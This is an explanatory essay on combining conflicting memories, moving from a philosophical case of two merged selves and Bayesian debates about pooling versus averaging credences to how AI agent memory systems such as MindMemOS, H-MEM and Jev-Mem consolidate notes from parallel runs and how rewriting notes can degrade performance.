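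Meacham has another version for people who don't know what they used to believe. They should take each earlier belief state they might have had, work out the credences conditionalization would have given them from it, and average the results, weighted by how confident they are now that each state was theirs. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* objects that this offers no guidance to someone with no opinion about her earlier credences. The merged Nora might be in that position, since she can picture the chair's face without knowing how sure Lisbon Nora was. The paper also objects that the rule abandons what is distinctive about Bayesian updating, because it replaces a person's earlier credences with her present beliefs about them, which can be wrong even when she is certain of them.

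### Past selves as other people

Hedden thinks that what a person ought to believe depends directly only on her present state of mind, so we shouldn't start from her earlier credences. Her beliefs about her own past opinions should count just as her beliefs about other people's opinions do. He imagines a teletransporter that destroys a woman's body in New York and makes one duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. He argues that to decide what the woman in Los Angeles should believe, we need to know what evidence she has, but not whether she is the woman who left New York.

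In a case by Frank Arntzenius that Hedden and Meacham both discuss, a coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If he goes by sea, the guardians replace his memory of the voyage with a memory of the mountains as he enters. Suppose he goes by the mountains. On the road he is certain of this, and since he learns nothing new at the gate, conditionalization would keep him certain. But once inside, he knows that he would have the same apparent memory either way, so Hedden thinks his credence that he came by the mountains should drop to one half. His recollection now multiplies the odds of the mountain route by 1. The same would be true of the merged Nora's recollection of approval if the machine would have given it to her whatever the chair had decided.

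Instead of conditionalization, Hedden proposes that at each moment a person should take the one rational set of prior credences and condition it on all the evidence she has then. The merged Nora can do this without settling who she is. She treats the two recollections as evidence from two witnesses and asks how good each witness was. Hedden hesitated over fusion because he didn't see how two people could combine into one, or which of their beliefs and desires the new person would have, and he didn't want his case against conditionalization to depend on it.

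Hedden's proposal assumes that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational set of credences. Many philosophers reject this, arguing that jurors can disagree about a difficult case without any of them being unreasonable. Hedden replies that jurors bring different background knowledge to a trial, and that a juror can fall slightly short of ideal rationality without being foolish. He allows that there may be no single correct way to balance virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power. In that case, he thinks a person should adopt the whole set of reasonable credences instead of picking one. If Brown's and Smith's starting points mark the limits of that set, their successor's opinion would be the whole range from 0.49 to 0.79. Meacham would let the successor settle on 0.6, but Hedden would consider that more precise than the evidence supports.

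*Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* raises a problem that applies to a merged mind. Suppose a person remembers that a bird looked blue, and it now looks to her as if it isn't. If her evidence includes both that the bird is blue and that it isn't, her evidence is inconsistent, and no credence can be conditioned on a contradiction. The merged Nora would have the same problem if her evidence were that the chair both approved and rejected the budget.

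The odds calculation avoids the difficulty because its only evidence is that each woman has a certain recollection, and those two facts are consistent. The paper rejects this solution because it ties a formal theory to one particular account of evidence. Instead, the paper proposes giving each conflicting claim a credence equal to the person's confidence that the more reliable process produced it. If she is three times as confident in the earlier look at the bird as in the present one, "it was blue" gets 0.75 and "it wasn't" gets 0.25. If she has no view about which look is more reliable, each gets 0.5.

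This is a sensible fallback for someone who knows very little, but it doesn't work well for the merged Nora. She is certain that Lisbon Nora was the more reliable of the two, so she would have to give approval a credence of 1, even though Lisbon Nora gets one decision in ten wrong. The paper acknowledges that its formula leaves out how much more reliable one source is, and offers it mainly as an illustration. The formula also leaves out how often this chair approves budgets, which made the difference between 0.79 and 0.49.

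Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, accepts for the sake of argument that Hedden is right about what a person should believe at each moment, but denies that this settles every question about rationality. Reasoning, like an arrow's motion, happens over time and not at any single instant. A series of lightning strikes could rearrange someone's credences exactly as conditionalization requires, but she wouldn't have reasoned well. This matters for Nora because the machine might leave her with a credence of 0.79 when she wakes up. That may be the right number, but she wouldn't have reached it by weighing the recollections, and she might not know how to revise it if she learned that the café had been quiet after all.

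Podgorski also thinks causal links explain why a person's own past matters specially when we judge how she reasons, since reasoning consists of mental states that cause one another. Both of Nora's streams are causally linked to her, so his reply gives her no reason to favour Lisbon over Oslo. He does not dispute Hedden's claim that her past opinions carry no extra weight as evidence.

### Averaging credences and pooling evidence

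One argument for bringing the two women's credences together somehow is practical. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, discuss David Christensen's story about a married couple out shopping. The husband thinks the chance of rain is 25 per cent, and the wife thinks it is 50 per cent. A bookie bets with each of them at odds each finds fair. If it rains, the bookie wins $3 from the husband and pays the wife $2, and if it stays dry, he pays the husband $1 and wins $2 from the wife, so he makes a dollar either way.

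Christensen concluded that losing money in this way doesn't show that anybody is irrational, since a couple can reasonably disagree about the weather. Easwaran and Stern think whether such disagreement is reasonable depends on whether the people share a goal and can coordinate. If one member of the couple buys picnic food for dinner while the other buys ingredients for a roast, they have gone wrong. On Thursday the two Noras could reasonably have held different credences about the budget, at least if they had no joint decision to make. After the merger, a single woman has both women's information and has to decide what to spend, so the reasons for agreement are about as strong as they can be.

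Easwaran and Stern also report an argument by Sarah Moss that two people who measure accuracy in the same way should split the difference, because the average of their credences has the best total expected accuracy. One common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the difference between a credence and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. Credences of 0.9 and 0.3 have a total inaccuracy of 0.50 if the chair approved the budget and 0.90 if not. If both women moved to 0.6, these totals would fall to 0.32 and 0.72. Easwaran and Stern accept that some compromise would be an improvement, but they don't think it has to be the average.

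For the merged Nora, the relevant comparison is between the average and the result of pooling the evidence by combining the recollections themselves.

| What the two women recall | Lisbon Nora's credence in approval | Oslo Nora's credence in approval | Average | Pooled evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| They disagree, from even odds | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| They disagree, and approval was unlikely (0.2) | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
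| They agree independently, from even odds | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Averaging gives a worse answer in every row if the assumptions hold. In the thousand calls, the chair approved the budget in 79 per cent of the cases where the women disagreed in this way, so a successor with a credence of 0.6 would be too cautious. The error is clearest in the last row, where each woman has a separate reason to believe in approval, but an average can't exceed the higher of their two credences. For two copies of the heating recollection, though, 0.80 is correct. The credences are the same in both cases, so someone who looks only at them can't tell whether she has two reasons or one.

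The merged Nora can sometimes pool the evidence even if she has forgotten it. If she knows that the women had the same credence before the call and gained independent evidence afterwards, she can multiply their final odds and divide by the odds they started with. In the second row, that is 9/4 × 3/28 ÷ 1/4, which gives 27 to 28 again. Without the division, her credence would be about 0.19, because she would have counted the chair's reputation once for each woman. Double counting can affect shared opinions as well as shared recollections.

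Averaging makes more sense when she has only the two women's credences and can't examine the evidence behind them. Even so, if she has reason to think that one woman was better informed, she should give that woman's credence more weight.

### When to leave a conflict open

The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs. If the merged Nora doesn't know whether Oslo Nora joined the call from a café or a quiet office, she may have to allow for a reliability anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 for Oslo Nora. Starting from even odds, the probability of approval then ranges from 0.86 down to 0.5. She could say that approval is at least as likely as rejection, but an estimate of 0.79 would be more precise than her information justifies.

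She might also leave the question open because she can easily settle it by checking the minutes of the meeting, and nothing may depend on the budget before then. If she has to act first, she should consider what a mistake would cost. Suppose buying a cheap flight now would save her 100 euros if the chair approved the budget but lose her 400 euros if the chair rejected it. Buying the ticket makes sense only if the probability of approval is above 0.8, so at 0.79 she should wait, even though she thinks approval is much more likely than not.

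A person can leave a conflict between recollections open and still give one of them a credence above one half. If the two women were equally reliable and the chair approves one budget in five, the merged Nora should think approval unlikely, even though she can't tell from the recollections alone which woman was wrong.

However confident she is in either recollection, she would do well to keep both and remember where each came from. If she let the approval replace the rejection in her memory, she would have no other recollection to reconsider when a colleague told her that Lisbon Nora's sound had cut out just as the chair announced the decision.

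## What happens when AI systems combine memories from parallel runs?

The machine that merges the two Noras is imaginary, but software can already combine information saved by several copies of one AI system. A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict what comes next, and an AI agent is such a model connected to tools that let it open files, run programs or send messages. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. A run is one continuous stretch of work. A company can start many runs from the same weights at once, and the runs ordinarily leave those weights unchanged. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explores unfamiliar software in up to four runs at once and then adds what each run learned to a common memory.

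Suppose a company is organising a conference. At nine o'clock it starts two runs of one model with the same file of notes, one to deal with the venue and the other with the caterers. By eleven both have finished, and the company wants the next run to benefit from both. The two runs resemble the two Noras because they share everything up to nine o'clock and differ afterwards.

Quasi-memory requires that someone was aware of the remembered event. We don't know whether a run of a language model is aware of anything. If it isn't, the next run can get information from the two earlier runs, but not quasi-memories, however good the causal link is. We can still ask what kind of causal link connects the runs.

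### Transcripts, notes and weights

The simplest way to combine the runs is to save a transcript of each and place both in the context of a new run, meaning the text that the model can draw on while it works. A model in the middle of a run also works from the text so far, and in most current models the internal state for each word depends only on the weights and the text up to that word. A new run that starts with the venue transcript therefore computes nearly the same states as the venue run had. Using a transcript this way looks like reading someone's notes, which Shoemaker's requirement of an M-type causal chain would exclude. But someone who reads a diary doesn't get back the writer's brain states, so in this respect a transcript is more like a memory trace than a diary is.

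This works only for the transcript that comes first. If the catering transcript comes second, the model computes its states for that transcript with the venue transcript also in its context, which wasn't the case in the original catering run. The match also fails if the transcript leaves out something that was in the original context, such as an image.

Whether this link is M-type depends on what counts as ordinary remembering in a model. If a run remembers its own opening words by way of the text, then a chain that passes through the same text to a later run is about as similar to ordinary remembering as it could be. If a model doesn't remember anything even within a run, we have no ordinary case to compare the chain with.

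Transcripts also raise the problem of misidentification. They label each passage as coming from the user, a tool or the assistant, but a developer can paste another model's words under the assistant's label. A successor that relied on that label would be right that something wrote the passage but would misidentify the writer. The label also can't show which of the two runs wrote a passage, because both transcripts use the same label for the assistant.

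Transcripts are long and contexts are limited, so many systems have a model write shorter notes and pass only those on. This method, called consolidation, is the closest to testimony. If the venue run writes down only that the doors open at eight, the next run can't find out whether the venue manager sounded sure. Anna was in the same position when she had forgotten the jug and knew only what Ben told her.

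Developers could also train the model further on both transcripts. This adjusts the weights to make the text in the transcripts more probable, and the model may then be able to answer questions about the conference with no notes in its context. That seems more like remembering than reading, but the same procedure would work on a novel or a stranger's emails, and it doesn't record which run a passage came from unless the training text includes that information. Noonan's hypnotist did something similar when he used an old account of a person's early life to induce a vivid recollection of it. One difference is that the hypnotist's account was written after the experiences it described, whereas a transcript contains the text that the run itself worked from.

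The last method is to average weights. Neither the venue run nor the catering run changed the model's weights, so developers first have to train one copy of the model on the venue transcript and another on the catering transcript. Suppose training raises a certain weight from 0.2 to 1.0 in the first copy and leaves it at 0.2 in the second. The average is 0.6, so the merged model keeps only half of the change.

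*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) addresses this dilution in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Its method, RAM, preserves and rescales the changes unique to one agent. On tests in which models had to call software functions correctly, RAM averaged 77.51, higher than any existing merging method in the comparison. On long-context memory tasks, a variant called RAM+ averaged 77.57, and in several settings it beat the agent that specialised in those tasks. These scores measure skills, and a merged model could keep the skill of finding facts in a long text but lose a particular fact that only one copy had learned, such as when the doors open.

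Averaging the copies' weights resembles surgeons combining two people's memory traces, because no text passes between the copies when they merge. Shoemaker would still ask how the facts got into the weights. If each copy learned them from a transcript, the causal chain as a whole still includes text.

### One consolidation pass

Most work on combining runs that is relevant to conflicting recollections concerns written notes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a consolidation feature called "dreaming" on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews an agent's sessions and memory stores and looks for patterns. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that agents add to their notes a little at a time, so duplicates, contradictions and outdated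 entries build up over many sessions. A dream produces a new set of notes from the existing notes and past transcripts. It leaves the old set unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

*Auto-Dreamer* (2026) uses a fast writer to take notes on each session and a slower consolidator that learns to reorganise notes from many sessions. The design follows a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus quickly stores single episodes and the neocortex gradually extracts what they have in common.

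Suppose the conference company has these notes at eleven o'clock:

| Time | Written by | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9:00 | An earlier run, copied to both | The hall holds 200 people |
| 10:05 | Venue run | The doors open at eight |
| 10:10 | Venue run | The manager wants a phone call |
| 10:20 | Catering run | The doors open at nine |
| 10:40 | Catering run | The manager wants an email |

The system first has to select which notes to compare. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes methods ranging from comparing a new note with a few similar ones, through merging notes within a cluster, to reorganising the whole store. *MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab that groups notes around an entity, such as a person or a place. Here it would group the notes about the hall, but it would need to keep the two notes about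 "the manager" apart, because one refers to the venue's manager and the other to the caterer's. Each run could write "the manager" without ambiguity because it was dealing with only one. The merged Nora has the same difficulty with beliefs about "here".

Grouping by time doesn't solve this problem. *H-MEM* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that organises notes by day, week, month and year, and combines those that are similar enough. The required similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and then 0.6 at higher levels. But parallel runs happen at the same time, so their notes are grouped under the same day.

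The next step is to look for conflicts. MindMemOS, whose consolidation process is also called dreaming, uses a language model to find contradictions, duplicates, fragments that complete one another and notes of little value. It checks that the notes in each group are about the same subject and provide enough evidence to act on, then uses a language model to plan the changes. In the conference example, it should find that the two notes about the hall's capacity are duplicates and that the two about the doors conflict. The duplicates are copies of one earlier note, so the system shouldn't count them as two independent reports.

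It then has to handle the conflicting door times. Anthropic's dreaming replaces a contradicted entry with the latest value. MindMemOS can archive an old note and mark the new one as superseding it, though it favors keeping both and linking them when their order, or which entity a note describes, is unclear. Using the latest value makes sense when facts change. If the venue manager had said eight on Monday and nine on Tuesday, the second answer would probably be a correction.

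With parallel runs, a later note may not be a correction of an earlier one. The catering run wrote its note fifteen minutes after the venue run, but it hadn't seen the venue run's note, and it may have been later only because the caterer was slow to answer the phone. The venue's manager is probably the better source on when the venue opens, so a system that kept only the latest value would discard the better evidence.

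H-MEM's instructions tell the language model to "record the conflict rather than choosing one side". The model writes a single entry that contains both claims and lists the sources for each. It may combine notes only if they concern the same subject and the same relation or attribute, and it can leave any number of notes as they are. For the doors, the entry would list eight from one source and nine from another.

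*Jev-Mem* (Jiang, Li and Li, 2026) offers a different way to preserve both accounts. After every 20 new notes, a fast decision model compares some of them and chooses whether to keep two notes separate, merge them, turn repeated episodes into a general pattern, or mark the case as uncertain. Its instructions recommend keeping contradictory accounts separate. The system can write a merged or more general note only if the model gives that choice a probability of at least 0.85 and gives the notes a contradiction score below 0.85. The system could therefore still merge a pair with a contradiction score of 0.8, which seems permissive, but the original notes remain in the store.

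Both designs follow the advice to keep the merged Nora's conflicting recollections of the budget. But a run that uses H-MEM would see the conflict whenever it retrieved the entry about the doors, while a run that uses Jev-Mem might retrieve only one of the two notes. Jev-Mem checks the notes it has retrieved for contradictions before treating them as sufficient, but that check can't reveal a contradiction with a note it hasn't retrieved.

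Finally, the system should record where each claim came from. MindMemOS links a merged note to the records that support it, and keeps the original message's time, its position in the conversation and the sender's role. For parallel runs, it would also help to record which run each message came from, since both runs contain assistant messages from the same morning. The company could then see that "nine" came from the catering run and ask whom that run had spoken to.

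*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a permanent log of events and uses a fixed rule to calculate summary facts from it. In one example, a robot fails three times to grip a glass cup with a force of 15 newtons and succeeds twelve times with 25. The resulting summary lists 25 newtons as the recommended force and links to the events it was calculated from. The rule gives the same result whatever the order of the events, so it would suit parallel runs, which have no single correct order.

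The "identity" in the paper's title is a cryptographic code calculated from a file that describes the agent. Two copies with the same file would have the same code, so the code couldn't show which copy had gripped the cup. In simulations with 1,000 decisions and ten random starting points, Qin and colleagues' method reduced unproductive attempts by 79.8 per cent compared with a control that used calibrated confidence estimates. The tests used invented data, and counting successful grips is easier than deciding which of two people is right about the doors.

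### When rewriting makes memory worse

Even without a conflict, rewriting notes can damage them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, which involve working out how to transform coloured grids. The model had solved all 19 without any memory. It then went through the set repeatedly, rewriting its notes after each puzzle with the correct solutions available. By the tenth round, it solved only ten of the 19 puzzles (52.6 per cent) when it used those notes. (The paper's text rounds the result differently, to 54 per cent, and its abstract wrongly gives that as the share the model failed.) When the model instead wrote its notes from all 19 solutions in one update, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds.

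Nineteen puzzles is a small set, and a model that solved them all once might not do so again. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5 per cent of the puzzles per attempt, and it solved each one at least once. After ten rounds of rewriting, its average fell to 38.5 per cent, and it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten attempts. The fall in the average is the better evidence, because the researchers had chosen these puzzles because they were solvable without memory.

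The order and grouping of the updates also mattered. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, success rates were 17 to 38 percentage points lower with notes that a model updated in batches than with notes it wrote from the same records all at once. Writing notes separately for each type of task worked better than mixing the types. When a model mixed them, it sometimes dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. A lesson about picking something up and putting it somewhere could then mislead an agent that had to clean the object first.

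One set of notes for WebShop, a simulated online shop, contained a routine that led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now". When the researchers deleted that routine, the agent succeeded more often.

These experiments used a pool of records or a single stream, not parallel runs. But parallel runs often do different jobs, so combining their notes mixes different types of task. If the system adds one run's notes first and then uses the other's to revise them, the result may depend on whose notes were added first. Combining notes from several runs that do nearly the same job could cause a different problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model many puzzles of the same type, its notes became too specific, and its performance collapsed on simple variations.

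To find out which part of the process did the damage, they restricted what the model could do when it updated its notes:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the original records, without consolidation | 76.6 |

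Hiding the old notes helped because their mistakes could no longer influence the new notes. This suggests that parallel runs should each write their notes before seeing the others'. They should also keep the original records, since every method that condensed them did worse.

More recent models had the same problem when a coding agent could inspect, revise and delete its own notes. GPT-5.5 solved 78 per cent of puzzles without memory, reached 80 per cent with it, and fell to 68 per cent after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28 to 40 per cent and then fell to 18, and GLM 5.2 rose from 22 to 44 and fell back to 22. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and then fell to 48, so it still did better with its notes than without them.

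When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate a record, the agents mostly kept their records and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate every time. Consolidation isn't always harmful, though, and agents can't keep every original record forever.

### Tests with contradictory notes

Liang and colleagues tested MindMemOS on a benchmark that follows each fact with a contradictory version and counts the later one as correct. With GPT-5-mini, dreaming raised accuracy from 54.5 to 58.5 per cent and moved 22.5 per cent of the active notes into an archive. With the older GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 37.7 to 45.9 per cent. GPT-5-mini still did poorly on questions that required several facts, answering 25 per cent correctly after dreaming, up from 19 per cent.

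One question was what Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for. An earlier note correctly said the manga *Rurouni Kenshin*, and a later one falsely said the cartoon *The Fairly OddParents*. Before dreaming, the system answered *Rurouni Kenshin*. During dreaming it archived the true note, and afterwards it gave the false answer, which the benchmark marked as correct. The test therefore shows that the system can follow a rule about which note to prefer, but not that it can tell which note is true. If the notes had come from two parallel runs, the same rule would have made the answer depend on which run finished later.

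The tests of H-MEM and Jev-Mem used records of conversations. On LongMemEvalS, which has 500 questions about long conversations with an assistant, H-MEM answered 89.2 per cent correctly, compared with 82.8 per cent for the next-best system. On another benchmark, LoCoMo, its accuracy fell from 92.0 to 89.5 per cent when Yu and colleagues removed its long-term summaries. Jev-Mem scored 0.777 on LoCoMo, compared with 0.700 for the best of the other systems that Jiang and colleagues tested. We can't compare this with H-MEM's result because the two teams used different sets of questions and different grading methods. None of these figures isolates the effect of the instruction to record conflicts or the option to keep accounts separate, and the systems also differ from their rivals in how they organise and search their notes.

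| System | What it can do with a contradiction | What the researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| MindMemOS | Archive the older note, or keep both and link them | Ordered lists of facts |
| H-MEM | Record both claims and their sources in one entry | Single conversation histories |
| Jev-Mem | Keep the two accounts as separate notes | Single conversation histories |
| RSIAgent | Revise or remove outdated notes | Software tasks, after parallel exploration |

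### RSIAgent's parallel runs

RSIAgent is the only system in the table whose test involved parallel runs. One model, Kimi-K3, proposes practice tasks, and another, GLM-5.3, attempts them. Kimi-K3 also checks the results without seeing GLM-5.3's notes or private reasoning. In the first stage, the system aims to complete about eight practice projects, up to four at a time. Parallel runs start from the same copy of the memory and afterwards update it in turn. In the second stage, the system practises harder tasks one at a time. It then freezes the memory and uses it on the test tasks.

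On 82 computer tasks from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, this exploration raised the average score from 71.97 to 78.98 per cent and the number of fully completed tasks from 31 to 35. On 67 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, the average rose only from 83.75 to 84.82 per cent, and completed tasks from 33 to 34. For tasks the system had not finished exploring, Zhu and colleagues kept the score it had achieved without exploration.

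They also compared the two stages on four of the OSWorld tasks. The average score was 65.52 per cent with the parallel stage alone, 56.50 with the sequential stage alone, and 74.54 with both. The parallel stage improved on the original score in all four tasks, so notes from several runs can be useful to a later one. But the two stages used different kinds of practice task. To measure the effect of running in parallel, the researchers would have to run the same practice projects one after another and compare the results.

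The scores also don't measure how well the memory preserves each run's discoveries. An agent can repair a spreadsheet with a trick that one run found, even if its notes don't record which run that was. And if all four runs record the same mistaken lesson, their agreement is weak evidence for it, because they had the same weights and started from the same notes. A more direct test would give two runs different facts, including some that conflict, and combine their notes in both orders. The researchers could then ask the next run what each earlier run had found, and check whether its answers changed with the order.
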